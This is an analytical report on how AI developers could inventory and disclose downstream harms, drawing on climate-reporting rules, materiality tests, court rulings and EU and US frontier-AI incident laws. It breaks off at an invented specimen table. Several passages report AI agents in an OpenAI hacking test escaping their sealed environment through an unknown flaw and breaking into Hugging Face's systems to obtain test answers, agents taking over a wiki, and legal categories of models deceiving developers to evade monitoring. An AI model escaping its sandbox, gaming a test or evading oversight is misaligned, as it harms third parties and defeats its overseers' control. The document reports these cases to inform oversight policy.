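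The developer begins by locating the settings where the tool is used. Its records list only the software firm, so the firm has to supply the rest. City hospitals use the tool for 1.9 million patients, and a nurse checks every rating. Rural clinics use it for the other 100,000. They have no nurse on duty at night, and a larger share of their patients describe their symptoms in a second language. The developer marks the rural clinics as a priority setting because a mistake there is more likely and harder to catch.

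Next, it evaluates what has happened. The hospitals and clinics review the records of patients who became seriously ill after a low rating. They find 27 who would probably have received care sooner if a nurse had rated them from the start: 19 in the city hospitals (10 per million patients) and 8 in the rural clinics (80 per million). A reader who saw only the overall rate of 13.5 per million would miss this gap. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the model may not be the only cause, because rural patients may live further from a hospital and get worse on the way.

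| Harm | Exposure | Safeguards | Observed harm | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from delayed care, city hospitals | 1.9 million patients | A nurse checks every rating | 19 patients | Patients who later sought care elsewhere |
| Injury from delayed care, rural clinics | 100,000 patients | No check at night | 8 patients | The same, and the effect of distance |
| Privacy loss | 2 million patients' descriptions | The software firm deletes text after 30 days | One leak, affecting 1,800 patients | Who has read the text |
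| Fraud using the leaked details | 1,800 patients | Warning letters | Not counted (X) | Money lost to false bills |

In TNFD's version of the third step, the developer would assess the risks to its own business, such as a lawsuit or the loss of the contract. A harm report should put the patients first, and the severity test helps with that. The leak affected far more people than the delays did, but some of the delayed patients suffered permanent damage. The developer would probably rank delayed care first, and it should give its reasons, because a patient whose psychiatric history leaked might disagree. Among the delayed cases, it might rank the rural clinics above the city hospitals even though fewer patients were injured there, since each rural patient runs a higher risk and a check at night could reduce that risk.

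To prepare its response, the developer could require the software firm to send every night-time rating to a nurse on call. It could also test the model on symptoms described by people writing in a second language. The next report would use the same rows. If the clinics introduced the night-time check in March and injuries fell from 8 to 5, the developer could report both facts but could not yet claim that the check caused the fall, because such a small fall could easily be due to chance.

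The table also has gaps that the developer can't fill. A patient with a routine rating may go home and die of a heart attack without the clinic finding out, so the count of 27 is a minimum.

### General statements and poor comparisons

A company can fill the four headings without saying much. Under safeguards, the triage developer could write that it takes patient safety seriously and works with its customers to reduce risk. That statement would be true of nearly any company, and nobody could use it to find the rural clinics.

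AI reports already contain a good deal of such writing. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a study by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the Partnership on AI, reviewed more than 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, using the latest available at the end of July 2025. Of the 50 companies, 84% mentioned the risk of breaking laws or regulations on technology, but only 30% covered risks or opportunities from downstream customers and users. Among the technology companies, 44% did. These figures are on the high side because the researchers counted a topic as covered whenever a report contained relevant wording, and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases.

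Almost everything the companies wrote about effects on people and society was qualitative. Many listed bias or privacy as a risk without giving its severity, likelihood or trend, and some of the text looked like boilerplate. Companies in the same industry also differed widely in what they disclosed and where. Some published model or system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits, but left the findings out of their formal reports. An investor who read only the annual report might not learn that a test had found a serious weakness.

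The Partnership on AI's draft may do little by itself to improve this. It recommends combining numbers with context, but acknowledges that many AI impacts don't suit numerical measurement and leaves companies to choose their own metrics. It has no counterpart to TNFD's core indicators or to the disclosure of priority locations, though both could be adapted for AI. For each high-stakes setting, a developer could report the number of people affected, the share of decisions that a person checks, the serious harms it knows of and the share of deployers that supplied data. It would have to explain why it left out any figure.

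Core figures would make it harder for developers to obscure harms with general statements, but they wouldn't make all reports comparable. A developer whose model rates patients in emergency departments will have more injuries to report than one whose model answers questions about mild rashes, even if the emergency model is better. The IFRS Foundation's staff expect nature reports to become more comparable as more companies follow the same requirements, especially if governments make them compulsory. AI reports would probably become more comparable in the same way, but only among developers whose models do similar work for similar people.

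## Which harms companies report, and whether reporting changes conduct

A company whose models serve millions of people can't list every harm the models contribute to, so it needs a rule for which harms to leave out. Accountants call this rule a test of materiality. The choice of test would determine whether the eight patients injured in the rural clinics appeared in the triage developer's report.

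### Three tests of materiality

Under financial materiality, a company must report a matter if it could affect investors' decisions. In American securities law, a matter is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Under impact materiality, a company must report a matter if its effect on people or the environment is significant, even if it never costs the company anything. Double materiality requires a company to report anything that passes either test.

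In the fraud case, suppose the developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and the application maker has $30 million. A lawsuit for the full $9 million would cost the application maker 30% of a year's revenue, so its investors would want to know about the fraud. The same lawsuit would cost the developer less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, so it could reasonably leave the fraud out of its report. Under impact materiality, both companies would have to report the fraud because of what the pensioners lost.

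The best argument for financial materiality is that it ties disclosure to a definite decision by investors. A court can ask whether a missing fact would have mattered to someone buying shares, whereas honest companies could easily disagree about which effects on society are significant. A narrow test also keeps reports short enough to read. Supporters add that serious harms to other people tend to cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wants "materiality as the North Star" and rules that don't in practice dictate how companies behave, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

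Supporters of impact materiality reply that a harm affects a company's finances only if someone can make the company pay for it. A pensioner who never learns which model wrote the message can't sue the model's developer. The financial test therefore works worst for victims with little legal or market power, who also have the fewest other ways to find out what happened.

The case for double materiality is that each of its two tests misses things the other catches. A test of financial effects on the company could miss AI-written text that misleads millions of readers without costing the developer anything, and a test of effects on people and the environment could miss a patent dispute that ruins the developer without hurting any user. A harm with no legal consequences this year may also lead to fines if the law changes. But companies have to make two assessments, and the assessment of effects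 on people and the environment still relies heavily on their own judgement. Companies that follow the European Union's reporting standards, which use double materiality, are less likely to treat harms to affected communities as material than harms to workers or consumers.

Impact materiality seems the natural test for a harm inventory, because the inventory is meant to record harm to other people. A separate test would be unnecessary, though, if serious harms reliably became financial risks, because companies would then report them to investors anyway.

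### Incidents missing from securities filings

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with the risks companies describe in their SEC filings. Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks in public filings and can face legal liability for misleading statements. The study uses 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. The researchers sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination, privacy and fraud.

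Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, did most of the sorting, and a smaller model repeated part of it. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. The coder's agreement with Claude Opus 5.5, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers excluded most incidents because no SEC-registered company was involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from before and after the event, and could check whether the filings mentioned the type of risk that matched the incident.

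| Before the incident | After the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type disclosed | Risk type disclosed | 845 (44.5%) |
| Not disclosed | Risk type disclosed | 99 (5.2%) |
| Risk type disclosed | Not disclosed | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents thus belonged to a risk type that the company disclosed neither before nor after. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and independent news sites in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed how its search engine works. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed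 the first type of risk but not the second.

Differences between companies don't explain this gap. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 66% of its system failures but before none of its social system harms. For Microsoft, the figures were 60% and zero. We would expect this pattern if companies report harms that could cost them money. Fraud also fits, since its victims are mostly outside the company and filings missed 42% of fraud incidents.

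Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, and only 1% led a company to revise its risk disclosure with details of the technology, product or harm involved. A very general statement can count as disclosing a type of risk. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed", for example, counted as covering the false answers its Bing chatbot later gave.

Disclosure has become more common. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because the number of incidents with a disclosed risk type more than tripled since 2021, while the number with an undisclosed type stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per quarter. Companies also seem to have learned little from their own incidents. When a company began to disclose a risk type, it had been involved in an incident of that type in the previous year in only 6%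 of cases. Most companies added AI risks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which suggests that they were responding to general concern about AI. Disclosure barely improved for social system harms, and 96% of those since the start of 2024 had an undisclosed risk type.

The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad domains instead of 24 types, the disclosed share of social system harms rose from 2% to 42%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as covering damage to the information ecosystem. Matching by type seems fairer, since those two harms affect different people, but the 2% is not a precise measurement. For all incidents, the disclosed share rose only from 50% to 58%.

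The study also leaves out private companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic is also among the companies with the most incidents. The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss harms that the press didn't cover. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost, so some undisclosed harms may have been financial risks that companies should have reported.

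Harms that arise when other firms build products on a model barely appear in the study. In the main analysis, the researchers linked each incident to the company that provided or deployed the finished system. Including suppliers of components, such as a general-purpose model inside another firm's product, added only 53 incidents. The results hardly changed, but the small number probably reflects what journalists can trace more than how often such models contribute to harm.

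### The dispute over mandatory scope 3 reporting

If companies leave out harms that don't threaten their profits, a government could require them to report more, though climate reporting shows how difficult this can be. In 2022, the SEC proposed requiring public companies to report climate risks and, in some cases, scope 3 emissions. The Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small businesses within the US government, asked the SEC to reconsider how broad the scope 3 rules were, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. The SEC dropped scope 3 before it adopted the final rule in March 2024. The final rule kept scope 1 and 2 reporting for larger companies, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to scrap climate disclosure rules for public companies*.

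Even this narrower rule never took effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 because of legal challenges, stopped defending it in March 2025 and, on 29 May 2026, proposed to abolish it (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule*, 2026). Public pension managers objected that mandatory disclosure gives them information they can't always get elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). The SEC appears not to have made a final decision by early December 2026. Companies must still disclose material risks under the SEC's general rules (3BL Media, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*).

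California went further with SB 253, a 2023 law for companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) estimates that the law covers 1,971 companies. They were to report scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027. The state moved the first deadline from 30 June to 10 August, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025). It later moved the deadline again, to 10 November.

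On 9 November, the day before that deadline, a divided federal appeals court let scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead but found the scope 3 requirement probably unconstitutional. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations. Governments can regulate commercial speech more easily than other speech. The majority held that scope 3 figures concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and so need a much stronger justification.

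Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that, according to the court, California had submitted no relevant evidence that scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The court also found the link between scope 3 reporting and investors' decisions too remote. Companies would have to collect the data from others or estimate it from industry averages, and the court considered neither method accurate enough to justify a duty to report.

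The ruling covers only whether California can enforce the law while the case continues. A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without scope 3. If it can't, the state would probably lose scope 1 and 2 reporting as well.

The EU has kept scope 3 reporting but now requires it of fewer companies. Its 2022 sustainability reporting directive would eventually have applied to roughly 50,000 companies. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit it to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The deal kept double materiality, so companies still covered must report scope 3 emissions when these are material. It also let smaller business partners refuse to provide more information than a voluntary standard covers. Under a similar rule for AI, a firm the size of PocketOS could refuse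 to answer a developer's questionnaire about harm.

An American law that required AI developers to estimate harms caused through their customers would probably face the same objection as SB 253. Requiring facts about a developer's own operations looks safer, such as how many accounts it closed for fraud, how much of its traffic it can inspect and what it changed after a warning. The court accepted scope 1 and 2 reporting partly because companies did not have to "attribute culpability" or assign moral significance to their emissions. A law requiring developers to say whether they contributed to a harm or were only directly linked to it could fail because it calls for that kind of judgment, even though those categories work well in a voluntary report.

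### One figure for several readers

The court assumed that scope 3 figures exist mainly to inform investors and reduce emissions. Condon observes that people use them for many other purposes, and that a figure suited to one can be wrong for another. The GHG Protocol first promoted its accounts as a tool for companies' risk management and voluntary reporting. Investors now use scope 3 data to compare companies, which the protocol warns against, and banks use the data to estimate how much a change in climate policy could cost them.

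Condon lists five things these readers may disagree about: the period covered, the level of detail, double counting and boundaries, the importance of control, and trade-offs. For example, people who sue an oil company over climate damage need its past emissions, while an investor cares more about future ones. An investor worried about climate policy might avoid a company that makes injection pumps for diesel engines. Condon suggests that this investor should consider the future of the diesel engine, which can't be judged from the pump's share of a car's exhaust.

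Readers of an AI harm report would disagree in similar ways. In the fraud case, each reader below could ask the developer for its fraud losses and need a different answer.

| Reader | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| The pensioners' lawyer | Past losses, and what the developer knew at the time |
| The developer's insurer | Claims the developer is likely to face next year |
| The developer's safety team | Losses by product and customer, including small ones |
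| A national statistics office | Losses across all developers, with each fraud counted once |

A developer that published only the $9 million total would give none of these readers what they need. A list giving each event's date, use and estimated loss could serve most of them better because they could select the events they need, though the insurer would still have to make a forecast.

Condon also argues that it makes little sense to limit mandatory disclosure to scopes 1 and 2, because a company that pays another firm to carry out a risky process is still exposed to the risk. This conflicts with the court's view that scope 3 is too remote from investors' decisions. But Condon accepts that scope 3 figures are a poor guide to risk without details such as sector and location, so the disagreement is partly about whether companies can supply useful data.

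### Evidence that disclosure changes conduct

Supporters of mandatory reporting usually hope that it will reduce harm as well as inform people. The best evidence on whether it reduces harm comes from studies that compare companies subject to a new disclosure rule with similar companies that are not.

In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Downar and colleagues studied a 2013 British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. They compared affected companies with others in Europe, using plant-level data from the EU's emissions trading system, which covered both groups before and after the rule whether or not a company published its own figures. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others', with no significant change in their profit margins. The appeals court in the California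 case credited studies that found similar cuts, of approximately 7% to 8%, under mandatory scope 1 and 2 reporting.

Mine safety data measure harm more directly. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*. A 2010 American law required SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website, so the study could isolate the effect of showing them to investors. In the mines covered by the law, injuries fell by 13%, citations for safety violations by 11% and labour productivity by about 0.9%, compared with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC. Mine operators report their own injuries, so they might simply have reported fewer. But government inspectors issue the citations,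 so the fall in citations makes a real improvement more likely.

The clearest AI example of reporting that may have changed conduct is a 2018 audit by outside researchers. They tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested new versions of these products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The contrast suggests that being named led companies to improve, but the sample was only five companies, and nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier performance on the same test. The three named companies also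 knew which photographs the researchers had used, so their products may have improved less on other faces.

All of these studies concern a company's own operations or products. None measured whether customers behave better when a company reports harm among its customers, and California offered the court no evidence of such an effect for emissions. Value-chain reporting may still have an effect, but it would be harder to detect because a customer's emissions may fall for many reasons unrelated to a supplier's report. For AI, these studies are probably a better guide to hosted models than to open-weight ones, because a developer can change a hosted model much as IBM could update its software.

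A study of AI harm reporting would also need a measure from outside the reports, like the emissions trading data and the inspectors' citations. Banks' records might provide one for fraud, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for users' dependence on a chatbot.

The securities filings offer little evidence that general warnings change conduct. Allmendinger and colleagues describe several companies that acted after AI incidents. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. In both cases the pressure came from regulators, courts or the press, not from the companies' own filings. Official guidance can also lead companies to issue more warnings without making those warnings more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues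 cite cybersecurity research that found companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk regardless of their exposure.

### The incentive not to look

An AI developer mostly finds the harms its models cause by looking for them itself, so it can search less thoroughly if it dislikes the results, whereas a mine owner can't easily hide a citation issued by a government inspector.

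Suppose 1,000 frauds involve a developer's model in one year and its staff find 10% of them, so it reports 100. The next year it hires more investigators and blocks more fraudsters. The number of frauds falls to 500, but staff now find 40% of them, so the reported figure doubles to 200 even though fraud has halved. A rival that saw headlines about the increase might decide not to hire investigators. Amazon's deliberately broad scan of training data similarly produced most of the year's AI-related reports of child abuse material.

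Securities law gives companies another reason to stay silent. Under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, investors can't sue a company under the main anti-fraud rule for a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may be misleading investors. The SEC has settled such charges with Facebook and the education company Pearson. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to say nothing about an incident rather than mention it vaguely. Complete disclosure would also avoid misleading investors, but it would give the victims' lawyers evidence.

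Companies can also improve their figures by selling whatever causes the harm. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu studied sales of polluting American factories and found that pollution didn't fall afterward. The buyers tended to be companies under less environmental pressure, often with business ties to the seller, and the sellers' environmental ratings improved.

Value chain reporting makes it harder for a company to lower its reported harms by selling a harmful product, but only partly. If a developer sells its companion app but still supplies the model, the app's harms remain in the developer's downstream inventory. They disappear from that inventory if the new owner switches to another company's model, even if just as many users become dependent on the app. A developer that stops offering companion products altogether can more credibly claim to have reduced harm, although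 users may move to a worse rival.

A developer can also stop monitoring a harm without reducing it. Yang, Muller and Liang found a similar response in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), a study of American power plants. From 2010, plants that emitted more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year had to report to a public database. Their emission rates fell by 7%, but companies that also owned plants below the threshold shifted some emissions to those plants. An AI developer could move a troublesome customer to a contract under which it keeps no record of the customer's requests. The developer would then no longer count the harms from that customer's use. The change might also improve privacy, and the developer could present it that way.

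### Giving credit for the search

One remedy is to publish the search effort beside the result. In the example above, the developer could report 100 frauds found with a 10% detection rate and then 200 found with a 40% rate. Readers could divide each count by its rate:

estimated harmful events = events found ÷ share of events that the search detects

This gives 1,000 frauds in the first year and 500 in the second, so the improvement becomes visible.

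The developer would first have to measure its detection rate, which it could do by having a separate team plant 200 realistic fraud attempts a year among ordinary requests. If investigators caught 20 in the first year and 80 in the second, the rates would be 10% and 40%. With so few test cases, the first rate might be anywhere from about 7% to 15%, so the first year's estimate would run from about 670 to 1,500 frauds. The second year's would run from about 430 to 600, which is still a clear fall. A team can only plant frauds it has thought of, so if fraudsters invent a new method, the measured rate will be too high and the estimate too low.

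A developer can also estimate how many cases it has missed by having two teams search the same records separately. If one finds 60 frauds and the other finds 50, with 30 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's cases. If it has also found half of all cases, the total is about 100. The teams have found 80 between them, so they have missed about 20. But both teams will tend to find the obvious frauds, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. The developer should therefore present the result as a minimum.

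A developer has no count of harmful events for access routes it doesn't monitor, so it can only publish the volume of use and mark the harm as unknown. If it also reported how that volume changed each year, readers would at least notice when a large share of its business moved to those routes.

When a company sells a significant part of its business, the GHG Protocol requires it to recalculate its emissions for the earlier year it uses as a comparison. If it used to emit 100 tonnes and sells a factory that emitted 40, it compares its remaining 60 tonnes with a revised 60 and can't claim a reduction. This rule would transfer fairly well to AI harms. A developer that sold its companion app could remove the app's harms from the previous year's total and name the buyer, so that readers knew where to look for them.

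Companies that fear lawsuits should have legal protection when they report harms. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for pilots and others to report mistakes and near misses. The American aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to this system within ten days, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The SEC has a looser practice, stating that it doesn't second-guess companies' good-faith judgements about disclosing incidents.

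A similar protection for AI developers could stop courts from treating a promptly filed report as an admission of fault, while leaving victims free to prove their case from the underlying records. If it also blocked their claims, the pensioners would lose compensation for the sake of better statistics. The protection should lapse if the developer learned of the fraud and kept serving the same accounts. It should also require a minimum amount of searching, because a developer that hardly looked could otherwise report the few cases it stumbled on and claim good faith.

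Neither remedy would do much for social system harms, which involve few identifiable events and few victims who could sue. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities turn these harms into financial risks by fining the companies responsible. The European Commission can already fine very large online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act. A 6% fine for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would be $600 million, which any investor would consider material. The authority would still have to show what the developer had done wrong, so fines are more realistic for breaches of a specific duty, such as failing to assess a risk, than for a general decline in the quality of public information.

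## Applying the methods to frontier AI risk reports

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, already publish reports on how dangerous those models might be. The reports focus on catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and until recently most were voluntary. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. An account of downstream harm would fit naturally into these mandatory reports, though only the EU's rules come close to requiring one.

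### What the EU and three American states require

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers can try to show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

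Developers that sign the code report serious incidents to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so an incident in a customer's product can count. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

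The first report under the code closely resembles an entry in a harm inventory. It gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response. A later report adds the root cause and any related pattern, such as a series of near misses. If the developer lacks any of this information, it has to say so. The developer also has to check news stories, police reports and incident databases, and tell customers and users how to report incidents. But it has to monitor the model inside a finished product only if it provides or runs that product itself. For other companies' products, it can choose from a list of suggested methods.

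The American laws set a much higher threshold. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophe occurs, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
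- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

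| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same as California |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
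| What the public gets | No duty to publish incidents | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents. Illinois's law also starts on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits, with a public summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

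None of the harms in the earlier examples would meet the American threshold. The $9 million fraud would need to be more than 100 times as large, and the model would need to have acted largely on its own. The triage tool injured 27 patients, but the threshold is more than 50, and the tool did nothing resembling an attack or an escape. The PocketOS deletion didn't physically injure anyone. If these events had happened in the EU, the developer would probably have had to report the triage injuries once it knew about them. The fraud might count as serious harm to property. The PocketOS deletion probably wouldn't, because Railway recovered the data.

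Even a serious break-in may not count as a reportable incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents escaped their sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report this. Three of the four categories require kinds of actual harm that didn't occur, and it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. As they point out, officials often need a report to find out whether such conditions are met, so requiring proof of those conditions before a company has to report makes little sense.

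The EU's rules are broader but also have gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI also filed an EU report after its agents took over a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, no deadline in the code clearly applied because nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. The relevant duties also begin only when a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released.

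The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A regulator with complete inventories would not need to ask how many incidents had happened.

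### What frontier risk reports cover

The American reports contain little about downstream harm largely because of when they are published. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report lists the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as this report. On release day, customers have barely used the model, so the developer has almost no harm to report. The developer must publish a new report if it substantially changes the model, but neither the passage of time nor later harm to people requires one.

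Similarly, the companies' own disclosures contain much more about tests than about use and impact after release. In the index by Wan and colleagues, signatories of the EU's code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. These policies may prohibit fraud, for example, but they don't show how many customers commit it.

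Safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, are also mainly about the future. Under the code, developers are to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, and decide in advance which safeguards each level requires. A framework would not normally record a customer's outage or a patient's injury, though either could prompt a review of the framework.

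OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach described real harm to another company, but it concerned OpenAI's own test, not a customer's product. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that remained open in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there were earlier warning signs. They don't blame OpenAI, which gave its summary voluntarily, and they note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short description.

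The best existing place for a downstream account is the Model Report that signatories of the EU's code send to the AI Office. It must describe how people have used the model, how the developer expects them to use it, and what remains uncertain about the products others will build on it. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months, and may have to do so sooner after a serious incident or near miss. The developer could attach a statement of downstream harms to each update. The public would see little of this under the current rules, because developers publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

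### Why a record without catastrophes proves little

An inventory is a good way to learn about harms that happen often. It is a poor way to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. Suppose a developer's models have been in use for a total of ten model-years (one model in use for one year is a model-year) without a catastrophe. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is:

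upper bound = −ln(0.05) ÷ model-years ≈ 3 ÷ model-years

With no catastrophes in ten model-years, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.3 a year, or one catastrophe every three and a third years. The true rate may be far lower, but ten model-years are too few to establish that. Even at a rate of 0.1 a year, the developer would have a 37% chance of getting through ten model-years without a catastrophe. Lowering the upper bound to one in 1,000 per year would take about 3,000 model-years without one.

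The formula also assumes that all the models are alike. If only the newest one can give useful help with a biological weapon, and it came out two months ago, the relevant record is one-sixth of a model-year and the upper bound is 18 catastrophes a year. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but their reasons come from evidence other than this record. Pooling the records of all developers would add model-years but wouldn't solve this problem, because their older models also lacked the new ability.

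A report on catastrophic risk therefore needs several other kinds of evidence beside the inventory.

| Evidence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether the model could give an attacker the help they need | Testers may not bring out everything the model can do |
| Safeguard tests | How often testers get past refusals and filters | Real attackers may find other methods |
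| Near misses | Failures that luck or a later check kept from doing serious harm | Somebody has to notice and report them |
| Exposure | How many people and critical systems rely on the model | High exposure doesn't mean that the model will fail |
| Scenario analysis | How a capability, an attacker and a failed safeguard could combine | Many of the probabilities are guesses |

The Hugging Face breach shows why near misses matter. It did limited financial damage and injured nobody, so an inventory sorted by harm done would put it near the bottom, even though anyone worried about loss of control could learn far more from it than from thousands of ordinary frauds.

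Scenario analysis can combine the other evidence into an estimate. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to use a model to build a weapon, the safeguards fail for 5% of them, and 1% of those who get help succeed. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years. If the safeguards fail for 20% and 5% of those people succeed, the expected number is 0.1 a year, or one in ten years. Ten years without an attack would hardly help to choose between these estimates, since the chance of that is 95% under the first and 37% under the second. Further safeguard tests would help more. If testers made 300 attempts and none got through, the failure rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1%.

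The code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it lets them use a word such as "moderate". A word is less misleading than a precise figure based on guesses. A range with stated assumptions would be better still, because readers could change any assumption they disagreed with.

### A specimen downstream statement

The statement below is an illustration, and its developer, Tarnside, and figures are invented. Tarnside sells access to a hosted model, T4, and publishes the weights of a smaller one, T4 Open. The statement covers January to June 2026 and begins with the release routes.

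| Route | Conversations | What Tarnside can inspect |
|---|---|---|
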